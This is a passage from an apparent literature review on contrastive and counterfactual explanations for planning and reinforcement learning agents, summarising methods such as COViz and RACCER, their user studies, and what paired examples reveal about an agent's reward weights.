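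Krarup and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers to use the program until they felt they understood a warehouse plan. Ten saw the plans side by side with the differences and costs highlighted, and ten saw them without the highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The paper's p-value, about one in ten million, is possible only if the test counted each person's several ratings as separate observations, so the difference is less certain than the p-value suggests. The study measured satisfaction but did not test what people had learned. Some participants still wanted to know the rules behind the plan and the reason for each action. The sentence template in the trade-off method gives that kind of reason.

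The two approaches have complementary strengths, and researchers have suggested ways to combine them. In the trade-off method, the person could set the upper limit on an attribute. If someone asks "why not get there in under four minutes?", the planner would find the best plan that takes less than four minutes. Garlan described a similar design, in which a "why not?" question becomes a constraint and the program explains the consequences as trade-offs. He presented a plan for testing it with users but no results.

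Another option is to guess the foil. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil should reflect the decision-maker's reasoning. Lee and colleagues apply a related idea to robots by choosing demonstrations that depart from what the learner would expect. The 2024 paper also separates two terms that people often confuse. A contrastive explanation accounts for the difference between two outcomes, while a counterfactual explanation identifies a small change in the input that would have produced a different outcome. For agents that learn by trial and error, *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) simulates the agent's policy and the user's alternative and reports how their consequences differ.

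### What a foil can teach about the weights

Some foils reveal much more about the robot's reward than others. The table below continues the corridor example, in which the robot takes corridor A (two minutes, 5% risk of a collision). Corridor B comes from Garlan, and the others are invented for illustration.

| Rejected corridor | Time | Collision risk | What the rejection implies about c, the cost of a collision in minutes |
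|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 minute | 20% | At least 6.7 |
| C | 3 minutes | 1% | At most 25 |
| D | 4 minutes | 30% | Nothing |
| E | 1 minute | 90% | At least 1.2 |
| F | 1.5 minutes | 10% | At least 10 |

Corridor D is slower and riskier than A, so any robot whose reward penalizes delay and collisions would reject it, whatever the weights. Seeing D rejected would teach something about the robot's priorities only to a newcomer who thought its reward might favor long routes. Corridor E offers a trade-off against A, but it is off the frontier because B is just as fast as E and much safer. A learner who already knows that the robot rejected B learns almost nothing more from seeing it reject E.

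The same holds for any foil off the frontier. Some plan on the frontier is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so the robot prefers it to the foil under any positive weights. If the robot prefers its own plan to that frontier plan, it must also prefer its own plan to the foil. A person who knows the building poorly is likely to ask about routes like D and E. The answers may clear up a confusion, such as how crowded a corridor is, without teaching the person anything about how the robot trades time against safety.

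However, a foil on the frontier is not necessarily informative. Corridor F narrows the range more than B does, because it comes closer to being a better choice than A. But F differs from A by only half a minute and five percentage points of risk, and the trade-off method is designed to avoid alternatives this similar, since people may not notice what changed. As with the larger mud scenes, the most informative comparison is the hardest to read.

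Even with a well-chosen foil, the learner has to identify the difference that matters. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people four planning problems and asked them to explain why adding a constraint made a plan slower or impossible. In one problem, a driver had to deliver meat before it spoiled and could take only a small truck over a bridge. Of the 160 explanations, 123 were causal, giving a reason for the difference, and 37 only described it.

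The researchers then checked each reason by removing the fact it cited from the problem and seeing whether the gap between the plans closed. The gap closed completely for 159 of the 265 reasons, partly for 58 and not at all for 48. Many of those 48 came from a problem about a satellite with two cameras. People blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate the second camera. This was a real difference between the plans, but it did not cause the gap, because the satellite could do both while it was busy with other steps.

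A learner who compares two robot routes could make the same mistake, for instance by deciding that the robot avoids a corridor because of its narrow doors when the reason is the mud. Participants in the 2026 study answered questions only about time and feasibility, so they didn't have to weigh one objective against another, which is probably harder. They also wrote explanations instead of receiving them. The study suggests that a teaching explanation should show both plans and point out the difference that decided the choice.

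### Stating the weights or showing the behavior

It may be simpler to tell people that the robot counts a collision as ten minutes of travel. Corridor A then totals 2.5 minutes, B 3 and C 3.1, so people can see why the robot chooses A. The number also applies in any building, while the explanations about B and C only narrow it to between 6.7 and 25 minutes. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) addresses this question by comparing a broad range of ways to explain a reward in scenarios of varying complexity. Complexity matters because the corridor calculation is easy only once someone has listed the corridors and their risks.

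The Mechanical Turk study contains some evidence on this point, although its designers had another purpose. The study gave people in the group without explanations the user's prices, so they knew exactly which weights to apply. They had passed a test of applying those prices to a plan, and they could see the map. Yet when a route was wrong for those prices, they recognized it less than half the time. They had trouble finding the better route among the many possible ones. Sanneman and Shah had warned in 2021 about this gap between knowing a reward and working out the plan.

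The explanations helped because the planner found the alternative routes for participants. Someone predicting a robot's route in an unfamiliar building must think of the alternatives alone. Telling them the weights would leave them with the same problem as the group without explanations, and a contrastive explanation of an earlier route would help only if it had also taught them which alternatives to look for.

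Seeing the robot act might teach that skill, since a demonstration shows a complete route in a real layout and leaves the learner to consider what the robot passed up. It has the opposite weakness, because a learner who never thinks of the relevant alternative learns nothing about the weights from watching. Pairing a demonstration with one well-chosen foil would address both weaknesses. A fair trial would compare this pairing with the demonstration alone and with the stated weights, on maps no participant had seen.

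## Counterfactual states: which small change would alter the agent's action (2018–2023)

A foil is a different plan for the same situation, whereas a counterfactual state is a different situation. For example, a warehouse robot might take a detour to a shelf because a worker is in the way. The same warehouse without the worker is a counterfactual state, because the robot would drive straight to the shelf. If an agent takes action a in state s, a counterfactual state s′ differs from s as little as possible, but the agent's policy picks some other action a′ there. The methods in this section search for the smallest realistic change that would make the agent act differently.

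Most of this research concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error from the rewards it receives. The policy is usually stored in a neural network, so people can't read it directly. Old Atari video games are a common test because the agent sees only the screen and its strategy can be hard to guess from watching it play.

### Generating the counterfactual image

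The simplest approach is to search recordings of the agent's play for the screen most similar to the one being explained on which the agent acted differently, but even 25 million recorded screens may contain nothing close. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) proposed generating a new screen instead. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) described the method in full and tested it on more people.

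The method starts from a trained agent. The first part of the agent's network turns the screen into a list of 256 numbers, z, and the last layer turns z into a probability for each action, π(z). The researchers train several more networks on recorded play and then generate an image in four steps.

1. Encode the image. An encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers, E(s). A generator learns to redraw the screen from E(s) and the agent's action probabilities.
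2. Separate what determines the action from everything else. Left to itself, the generator would ignore the action probabilities, because E(s) already describes the screen. So another network tries to guess the probabilities from E(s), and the encoder's training rewards it for making that guess as uncertain as possible. E(s) then keeps mostly the parts of the scene that do not affect the agent's choice, and the generator has to get the rest from the probabilities.
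3. Move toward the other action. Simply setting the probability of a′ to 1 could produce strange images, because the agent itself rarely produces such probabilities. The method instead compresses z into a smaller space in which nearby points correspond to plausible states (with a network called a Wasserstein autoencoder). It then moves the current point z₀ gradually to a new point z_w that minimizes

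‖z_w − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z_w, a′))

The first term keeps the new point close to the old one, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely.

4. Decode the result. The generator combines the new action probabilities with the unchanged E(s) and draws the counterfactual screen. The program highlights the pixels that changed.

This method measures the size of a change as distance in a compressed version of the agent's own representation of the game, so the smallest change may not be one a person would call small.

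Some results are easy to read. In *Crazy Climber*, where the agent scales a building, one image shows that it would have climbed up if the enemy above it were gone. Others are wrong, such as one from the submarine game *Seaquest* that shows two of the player's submarines. Small objects such as bullets sometimes disappear.

In the 2019 study, 30 non-experts in machine learning rated screens from *Space Invaders* from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, generated ones 4.00, and images from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. The gap of nearly a point between real and generated screens suggests that people noticed flaws, though it was not statistically significant. Participants also rated their understanding of the agent before and after seeing ten counterfactual states. Fifteen ratings rose, eight fell and seven stayed the same, a pattern that could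 be due to chance (p = 0.098).

### Could people spot the flawed agent?

The 2021 study used a more objective test. Olson and colleagues trained two *Space Invaders* agents with similar scores, one of which could not see the part of the screen that contained its own ship. Sixty people played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which agent was malfunctioning and which object it could not see. Participants then studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent. Each explanation showed the original screen, the changed screen and the highlights, and participants ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a tally of their ticks and answered the two questions again.

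Half of the participants saw generated screens. The others saw the closest real screen from the agent's recorded play.

| Explanation | Picked the flawed agent before | Picked the flawed agent after | Named the flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated screen | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 60% |
| Closest real screen | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 17% |

Nobody in either group had identified the specific flaw from the videos. The drop from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant, but the real screens did not help much. They often differed from the original in many ways at once, with aliens added or removed, so participants could not tell which difference mattered. All 60 participants still reported that the explanations were useful, including those whose answers got worse.

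The generated screens worked well, but the task suited them. The counterfactual screens for the agent that could not see its ship never moved the ship, so participants could find the flaw by noticing which object always stayed put, without knowing what the agent was trying to do. The tally also helped, and several participants credited it with their final answer.

Olson and colleagues considered asking people to predict the agent's next action but decided against it. They cited earlier work in which people who used explanations to predict the actions of game-playing agents sometimes did worse than random guessing, because the agents succeeded in ways people found unintuitive.

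### Translating a screen from one action to another

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) treated the problem as image translation, the technique that turns a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the background. They sorted recorded screens into categories by the action the agent took on each one, and trained a network to translate a screen from one category to another.

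During training, the translated screen must pass as a real one, and a second network must classify it as a screen on which the agent would take the new action. Translating it back must also recover the original, which discourages changes unrelated to the action. The method needs only the agent's choices, not access to its network's internals.

To check the images, Huber and colleagues fed them back to the agents. The five agents took the intended action on 46% to 70% of the new screens, compared with 17% to 28% for Olson's method. For the two worst agents, more than half of the explanations were still false, since the agent would not have done what the caption claimed. A person inferring a reward from such pairs would be reasoning from bad evidence.

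The user study tested how well participants could identify the strategies of three *Ms. Pac-Man* agents trained with different rewards. The first agent's reward was the standard score, in which eating blue ghosts earns the most. The second earned points only for power pills, and the third earned one point for every step on which a ghost did not kill it. Participants saw five screens from each agent with the action it chose. A control group saw only these, while two other groups also saw a counterfactual for each screen, made by one of the two methods. Participants then chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and scored a point for each agent they got right.

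The control group averaged 0.8 points, the group with Olson's images 1.18 and the group with the new images 1.65. The new method's advantage over each of the other groups was statistically significant, but it is probably somewhat overstated, because removing inattentive people from one side of a comparison tends to raise that side's average. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group and excluded, among others, those who never looked at a counterfactual. This rule could not apply to the control group, which kept all 30 members, while the group with the new images kept 23.

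To measure whether people's trust was well calibrated, the study asked which of two agents they would choose to play for them if they wanted more points, and which if they wanted to survive longer. The three groups did about equally well. Choosing an agent requires some knowledge of the game as well as of the agent. An aggressive agent can score more by hunting blue ghosts, though people often assume that a player who survives longer will score more. Similarly, someone may know that a delivery robot avoids mud and still misjudge how late it will arrive.

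Neither set of counterfactuals made people more satisfied than seeing none. Participants who saw Olson's images were significantly less satisfied than the control group, and some people in both counterfactual groups complained about visual artifacts.

### Similar states that are out of reach

Both methods measure closeness by how alike two states are. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the wrong measure for an agent that acts over time. Their example is a chess position generated to show when a certain move would be best. It looks almost the same as the original position, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other. Chance is a second problem, because the surroundings may change while someone is bringing about the recommended situation, and the agent may then act differently than predicted.

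Their third objection matters more for learning a reward. An agent's action may depend on its goal or on how it weighs its objectives, but existing generators changed only the scene, which does not reveal either. If a self-driving car failed to slow down, the most useful explanation may be that it would have slowed if it had put more weight on safety and less on speed.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, addressed the first two problems. Their program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the agent would choose a′. It scores each sequence on three costs:

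- Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would take those actions. Suppose an agent that prefers the blue key could also open a door with the red one. A counterfactual in which it fetches the red key would misrepresent it.
- Stochastic certainty, despite its name, is the chance that the agent does not choose a′ after the sequence, which the program estimates by running the sequence several times.

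The total cost is a weighted sum of the three. The program builds a tree of possible futures, trying every available action from the most promising states. It then discards the states in which the agent would not choose a′ and returns the remaining state with the lowest total cost.

The RACCER paper tested its method on two small grid worlds. In one, an agent on a five-by-five board had to shoot a dragon and could chop down trees and walls that blocked its line of fire. Every counterfactual from RACCER was realistic and produced the intended action. On the dragon board, 76% of the counterfactuals from Huber's method were realistic and 58% produced the intended action. RACCER found a counterfactual for only about three-quarters of the requests on that board, mostly because it could not produce one when the agent would never take the requested action.

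Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people for the user study and kept the 121 who passed attention checks. For each of two agents, participants saw ten states, each with the agent's action and two counterfactuals, and then predicted the agent's action in ten more states without explanations. Those who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals were right 76.19% of the time, against 70.94% for Huber's method (p = 0.0185), a difference of about one correct answer in 20 predictions.

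This study comes closer to the central question of robot curricula than the Atari studies do, but it leaves much of that question open. It had no group that saw the agents' actions without counterfactuals, so it cannot show that either kind of counterfactual helped. The researchers also took the test states from the same set as the teaching states, on the same small board.

The two agents had learned from different rewards. One went around walls, taking longer routes that cost less, while the other chopped through them to finish quickly. Participants had to say which agent they would choose to keep costs low and which to finish fast. They were correct 53.17% of the time with RACCER and 58.62% with the other method, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. So people who could predict most of an agent's moves still could not tell which agent kept costs low. This may be partly because half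 of the counterfactuals showed when the agent would shoot, and both agents presumably shot the dragon whenever they had a clear line.

### Work since 2023

Later studies have extended these methods more than they have replicated them. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained a network to take the outcome a user wanted and generate the state in which the agent would have chosen the action leading to it. In their study, 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simulated kitchen and had to work out what someone had tampered with. Those who also saw images of the world the agent expected understood its behavior better. But the researchers had deliberately overfitted the agent to one fixed layout, so the images could have helped just by showing where a missing object belonged. As with the hidden ship, participants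 diagnosed a failure and did not have to predict behavior in a new setting.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) applied both approaches to an agent that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated sharing scheme. All of RACCER's counterfactuals were plausible, compared with 82% of those from the image-translation method, which was adapted to work on lists of numbers. RACCER took 35 to 191 seconds per counterfactual, depending on the version, while the other method took less than a millisecond after hours of training. A curriculum designer could generate examples in advance, so RACCER's delay matters mainly when a program has to respond to a learner's mistakes during a lesson.

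It is also uncertain whether people want the smallest change. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2025 study of decisions such as credit applications, began with a pilot in which the counterfactuals preferred by 20 online workers matched the closest ones in only 63.81% of cases. Another option is to show several changes at once, which is closer to the contrasting cases that teachers use. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an interface by Druce and colleagues that displays one game state with several preset modifications, such as a different player position, and the agent's response to each.

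### What a pair of states reveals about the reward

A state and its counterfactual lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary, where the policy switches from one action to another. For an agent that acts optimally, the two options are worth the same at the boundary itself:

w·(μ₁ − μ₂) = 0

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the feature totals that follow from each option. A single demonstration gives only an inequality, so a pair close to the boundary can be much more informative. The two mud demonstrations, which differ only in the length of the detour, form such a pair and put the mud penalty m between 2 and 4. If the detour could grow by tiny amounts, the switch would come at three steps and the learner would know that m is 3.

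A search for the smallest change may miss this pair. In the scene where the robot goes around the mud patch, the easiest edit is to erase the patch, after which the robot walks straight ahead. But any robot that loses points for each step would do the same on clear ground, so the new scene adds nothing to the lower bound m ≥ 2 from the original scene. Finding the upper limit on m requires a longer detour, which might mean adding several squares of wall.

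Restricting the search to reachable states helps a user who wants to bring about a different action, but it can make the results less useful to a learner. The delivery robot can change its position but not the walls. If nothing happens by chance, every state it reaches under its own policy lies on the route it has already demonstrated, so an ideal learner who saw the whole route would learn nothing from these states. A person might still learn something from a picture of the moment when the robot's choice changes. The informative states are mostly off the route, for example halfway down a muddy corridor from which turning back would take too long, and RACCER's fidelity cost penalizes them. A teacher can also show states the robot could never reach, such as a different building.

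Even with a well-chosen pair, the learner must still infer the reward from one action. In an example from Huber and colleagues, Pac-Man does not take the shortest path to a pill, and the counterfactual shows that it would have if a nearby ghost were absent. The agent seems to be avoiding the ghost, but its reward might either subtract points for being caught or count only pills, since a dead agent cannot collect any more. Agents with these two rewards would behave alike in many scenes, but they would differ if the game were about to end and a ghost stood beside the last pill within reach. An agent rewarded only for pills would take it, while one with a large enough penalty for being caught would stay away.

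## Counterfactual actions and trajectories (2018–2025)

An agent's choice often fits several rewards, and seeing what would have happened if it had chosen differently can help a learner tell those rewards apart. Most methods in this section keep the situation fixed, change what the agent does, and compare the two trajectories (the sequences of states and actions in all or part of a run).

### Turning a question into a foil policy

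A planner can answer "why not?" by planning again under a new constraint, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning usually has no planner to rerun. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (van der Waa et al., 2018) instead builds the alternative behavior from the agent's own estimates. In its example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left corner to the top right. Each step carries a small penalty, and forest squares carry a slightly larger one. Stepping into a trap or next to a monster carries a large penalty and ends the run. A user asks why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits the wall and then up. The program answers in four stages.

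1. Add a bonus for the user's suggestion. The agent already has a value Q(s, a) for each action, the total reward it expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The program learns a second set of values that favors the actions in the question and adds it to the first. Choosing actions by the sum gives a foil policy.
2. Let the bonus fade. The program multiplies it by exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the state the user asked about and σ sets how quickly the bonus disappears. Far from that state, the foil policy turns back into the agent's own.
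3. Simulate both policies with a model of how the environment responds, and keep the most likely run of each.
4. Translate and subtract. Classifiers turn each run into a list of plain descriptions, such as "next to a forest" or "in a trap". The explanation contains only the descriptions that appear for one policy and not for the other.

The bonus is meant to be just large enough to outweigh the agent's own preference. However, the printed formula subtracts the agent's immediate reward from the foil's, so a foil action with a lower immediate reward would get a penalty. The subtraction must be reversed for the method to work as described.

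The last step also discards the number of times each event occurs, which a learner needs to infer a reward weight. If the agent's route crosses one forest square and the foil crosses six, "in the forest" appears on both lists and drops out of the explanation, which shows only the kinds of event that differ.

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which helped them more. People preferred explanations of a whole strategy to explanations of one action, and more information to less. The researchers suggest that the single actions may have seemed too obvious to need explaining. The survey measured only preferences and didn't test learning, since nobody had to predict what the agent would do.

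*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) answers the same kind of question with a program that traces the chain of effects from the action an agent took in the strategy game *StarCraft II* and from the one the user expected, then reports only the differences. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim and Riedl (2022) train additional models alongside the agent to predict how each source of reward influences it in different states. They tested whether people could guess the agent's actions, which is closer to the test a curriculum has to pass. People who received explanations based on these models did better than people who received other standard kinds.

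*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with a counterfactual one, and five of them compare the rewards the two sequences earn. Total reward alone does not show which part of the reward caused the difference.

### Showing both outcomes, with the reward broken down

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) let the program choose the alternative action. Their method, COViz, picks the action the agent rates second best, which they assume is the most likely alternative and often the most informative one for a non-expert. They tested it on a simulated highway where a green car can speed up, slow down, change lanes or carry on. The car has no destination, so its reward depends only on how it drives.

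At every moment of 200 simulated drives, the program forces the second-best action, lets the agent drive by its own policy for seven more steps, and stores the result. It then goes back and continues the real drive. To choose which moments to show, it scores each one by

|V(s_chosen) − V(s_alternative)|

where s_chosen and s_alternative are the states that the two drives end in and V is the reward the agent expects from a state onward. The learner sees videos of the four highest-scoring moments, with some limit on overlap. In each, a red rectangle starts at the green car and moves away from it as the two futures separate.

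Amitai and colleagues combined the videos with reward decomposition, an existing method in which the agent learns a separate value for each part of its reward (here lane changes, high speed and driving in the right-hand lane). A bar chart shows how much each part contributes to the value of an action. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) had already paired the same kind of chart with still images of important moments.

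The delivery robot shows why the video and the bars should work well together. Suppose it takes an eight-step detour around one patch of mud instead of the six-step direct route. A video of both routes shows only that the penalty for the patch is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. The bars for the direct route would show −6 for steps and −3 for mud, but the learner could not tell whether the robot expected one patch with a penalty of 3 or three patches with a penalty of 1 each. With both, the learner can work out that the penalty for one patch is 3. The calculation is rougher on the highway, because the bars cover everything the agent expects in the future and the video covers only a few steps.

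The researchers trained three agents with different reward weights. The first, for example, earned 8 for the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for high speed. All three lost 3 for a collision. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk studied four moments for each agent and answered questions about which of two things the agent prioritized. In the first study, each participant saw one type of explanation, except for a control group that saw the selected moments with no explanation. In the second, everyone saw all three types.

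| Explanation | Correct answers, study 1 (115 people) | Correct answers, study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected moments only | 31% | not included |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bars together | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination was significantly better than every other condition, and videos alone and bars alone did not differ significantly. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have improved its results, but the first study did not have this problem.

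The scores are harder to judge in absolute terms. The paper describes both single explanations as better than random, but if each question offered only two answers, guessing would have scored 50%, and only the combination beat that. People who saw only the videos or only the bars may then have been misled as often as they were helped.

The combination helped most with the first agent, whose top two preferences were the right-hand lane and changing lanes. The researchers note that these two are correlated, which makes the agent hard to understand. A car has to change lanes to reach the right-hand lane, so a learner could easily mistake one preference for the other.

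People's opinions of the explanations did not match how much they learned. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked the videos first and 26 ranked the combination last. One participant called the combination too confusing. In the first study, the control group gave the highest average satisfaction rating and the fewest correct answers, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

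These are some of the best results for counterfactual outcomes, and they concern the reward itself. But participants could look back at the explanations while they answered, and they had to compare the agent's priorities, not predict its driving on a new stretch of road.

The rule for choosing moments may also make the learner's estimate of the weights less precise. A large difference in value is easy to see, but it often places only a loose limit on the weights. If the delivery robot walks through a patch of mud to avoid a 20-step detour, the detour would have lost it 17 more points, and the learner can conclude only that the mud's penalty is at most that of 20 steps. If the detour is four steps, the difference is one point and the limit is four steps. The researchers did try choosing moments by the gap in value between the agent's actions, but the car returned to its original path so quickly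 after one forced action that the two videos looked almost identical.

### Starting the agent somewhere unfamiliar

An agent that always starts in the same room may never visit the others, so its normal runs give little idea of how it would behave there. To show this behavior, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, used a program that runs the agent, pauses at a random point, and uses an exploratory policy to move it to a less familiar state. The agent then takes over again, and the learner watches the rest of the run. Because the exploratory policy uses legal moves, the agent could also reach every state it visits. In the experiment, the researchers programmed this policy by hand, which was possible because the grid had only four connected rooms.

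Participants watched ten videos and answered ten questions about the agent in parts of the grid where it had not trained. They saw random runs, runs that included the agent's most decisive moments, or runs from the unfamiliar states. In one task, with ten people per group, they chose which of three videos showed what the agent would do. Those who saw random runs were correct 4% of the time, compared with 15% for decisive moments and 36% for unfamiliar states. Guessing would give 33%. In the other task, they predicted whether the agent would succeed, and the groups scored 63%, 64% and 69%, with no significant difference.

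The 4% result is probably the most useful. These participants had watched the agent reach its goal repeatedly in its home room. In the new room it usually failed, and one of the wrong answers showed an agent that always succeeded. The researchers noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one place does well everywhere. Someone who had correctly worked out the agent's goal would have made the same mistake, since knowing the goal helps with prediction only if the agent can pursue it competently. Teaching people a reward therefore suits robots that plan well on new maps better than agents that have memorized one place.

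The unfamiliar runs did little more than stop people from being misled. They also included the room used in the test, so learners benefited from seeing more of the agent's behavior and did not have to apply a rule to a room they had never seen.

### Explaining a learned reward function

In the studies so far, the researchers knew the reward function. But some reward functions are neural networks learned from demonstrations or human judgments, and nobody can read off how much weight they give each feature. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) presents a pair of short trajectories from the same starting state, each with its average reward per step, to help people check whether such a function matches their values. For example, if a car gets +4 for driving straight and +2 for swerving toward the next lane, a user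 might suspect that the function penalizes swerving.

Showing the rewards makes each pair more informative than a demonstration. A robot's choice between two routes gives the learner only an inequality, but seeing both rewards gives an equation. In the mud example, the direct route of six steps and one patch would average −1.5 per step, or −9 in total. The steps account for −6, so the patch's reward is exactly −3.

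The program scores every possible pair on six criteria, taken from research on explanation, and adds the scores in a weighted sum.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Weight in the best of 30 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference between the two average rewards | 0.98 |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings | 0.98 |
| Diversity | Lengths, starting times and outcomes unlike those of earlier pairs | 0.58 |
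| State importance | A starting state where the policy strongly favors some actions | 0.53 |
| Realisticness | A high reward for the alternative, compared with the original | 0.30 |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories | 0.85 |

The researchers tried 30 random sets of weights and kept the set whose explanations taught their test learner the most. They suggest calibrating the weights for each user in a similar way.

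One study compared three ways of generating the alternative run. Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization grows a tree of possible action sequences from each state in the original run. It repeatedly picks a promising branch, adds an action, finishes the sequence at random, scores the resulting pair of runs, and passes the score back up the tree to guide the next attempt. Deviate and Continue makes three departures from the original run and then follows the agent's policy, with a 55% chance of stopping at each step. The third method takes random actions. On the weighted score, the tree search averaged 1.44, Deviate and Continue 1.32 and random actions 1.1. The tree search took about 15 seconds per explanation and Deviate and Continue about five.

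The alternatives from the tree search averaged fewer than three steps. Clips that short can show a robot stepping into mud, but they can't show whether it would walk eight extra steps to avoid three patches of mud.

### A program in place of the learner

Wehner and colleagues measured how informative the pairs were by training a neural network on them. The trajectories came from a small grid that represents a burning building, where an agent rescues seven people and can use a fire extinguisher. A program had learned the reward function from 1,000 expert runs. For each trajectory, the network received 46 hand-designed features, such as the number of people saved and the distance to the extinguisher. After training on 800 pairs, it predicted the average reward of new trajectories and the difference in average reward within each new pair.

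The measure of success was the correlation between these predictions and the true rewards. Pairs from the tree search taught the network best, followed by Deviate and Continue, with random pairs far behind. No correlation exceeded 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most about a third of the variation in rewards. The researchers think the reward function may be part of the reason, because it often scored similar situations differently.

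The experiment shows that the pairs contain information about the reward, but not that people would extract it, as Wehner and colleagues acknowledge. The network had 800 examples, while Lee and colleagues' participants watched five demonstrations. The network also received the 46 relevant features and could weigh them all at once, whereas a person has to notice what matters in a clip and can track only a few features. Giving more weight to short trajectories made almost no difference to the network's performance or slightly hurt it, but short clips might matter a great deal to people.

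The ranking of the methods also depended on the learner. When the researchers replaced the neural network with a simpler linear model, the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and Deviate and Continue scored higher than the tree search. The low correlations make this weak evidence about the methods, but if the ranking can change with the model, neither model reliably shows which explanations suit a person.

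The network's score also does not set an upper or lower limit on how well people would do. People already know that rescuing someone from a fire is good, so they may need far fewer examples than a network that starts from nothing. But that knowledge could mislead them if the learned reward function had a flaw, such as a reward for standing next to people without saving them, and the method is meant to find such flaws.

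Proxy learners are still useful for comparing thousands of candidate explanations with little effort before a study with people. Lee and colleagues also use a model of the learner to choose demonstrations, but then test them on people. Automatic scoring remains common. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which explains the reward models used to train language systems, scores an explanation partly by whether the reward then changes in the expected direction.

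### Alternatives that do better than the agent

COViz shows an action the agent considers worse. Another group of methods looks for actions that would have earned more than the agent did. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, do this for continuous actions, such as an insulin dose, which can take any value in a range. Given a run τ, their program looks for an alternative τ′ from the same starting state that earns more reward with the smallest change to the actions:

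minimize Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ), subject to G(τ′) > G(τ)

Here aᵢ and a′ᵢ are the original and alternative actions at step i, G is the total reward, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Changing a dose from 0.10 to 0.12 units adds about 0.2 to the sum. The program trains a new policy to earn a high reward minus a penalty for this distance, so it can produce alternatives for many runs at once. The program can also make the alternatives follow fixed rules. In one simulated hour of diabetes treatment, the original doses earned a reward of 12.8. The closest alternative earned 13.7 and followed a rule that the patient receives 0.03 units whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL.

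In a simulated moon landing, the method found a better alternative for 81% of test trajectories, compared with 61% for rerunning the agent's own policy. When the researchers varied gravity, the figures were 82% and 50%. A rule that switched off the engines in certain states cut the method's success to 31% and 42%. Each test set had only 12 trajectories of 20 steps, and the study had no human participants. In AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), Dong suggests that clinicians and engineers could use the alternatives to check an agent's decisions.

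*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches for several different action sequences that would have prevented a failure, so that users can choose the correction they like best.

Alternatives like these help find an agent's mistakes, but they can confuse someone trying to learn its reward. A learner who assumes that the agent chose the best doses would conclude that its reward tolerates high glucose. The program therefore needs to label the alternative as better, which gives the learner a valid constraint with the inequality reversed, w·(μ_alternative − μ_agent) > 0. Even methods meant to show good behavior can run into this problem. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) used each of two measures to pick out an agent's most important run, then tried deviations from that run. Every deviation made the outcome worse for the run picked by one measure, but some deviations from the other run did better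 than the agent, so that run was a poor example of what the agent should do.

### Does the alternative isolate one trade-off?

Whether a comparison teaches a weight depends largely on how many features differ between the two trajectories. Suppose the highway car stays in the right-hand lane at high speed for seven steps. In the alternative, it moves left behind a slow truck and comes back three steps later. By staying, the car gains three steps in its lane and three at high speed and gives up two lane changes, so the learner can infer

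3·w_lane + 3·w_speed ≥ 2·w_change

A car whose reward depends only on its lane and one whose reward depends only on speed would both stay in the same lane. If the left lane were clear, speed would be the same in both futures, and the comparison would show that three steps in the right-hand lane are worth at least two lane changes.

Extra differences do less harm when they favor the alternative. If the left lane were faster, the car would give up both speed and lane changes by staying, and the learner could infer that 3·w_lane is at least 2·w_change + 3·w_speed. If no weight is negative, 3·w_lane must then be at least as large as each of the other two terms separately. For a clear lesson, the agent's choice should therefore gain on only one feature, but none of the methods requires this.

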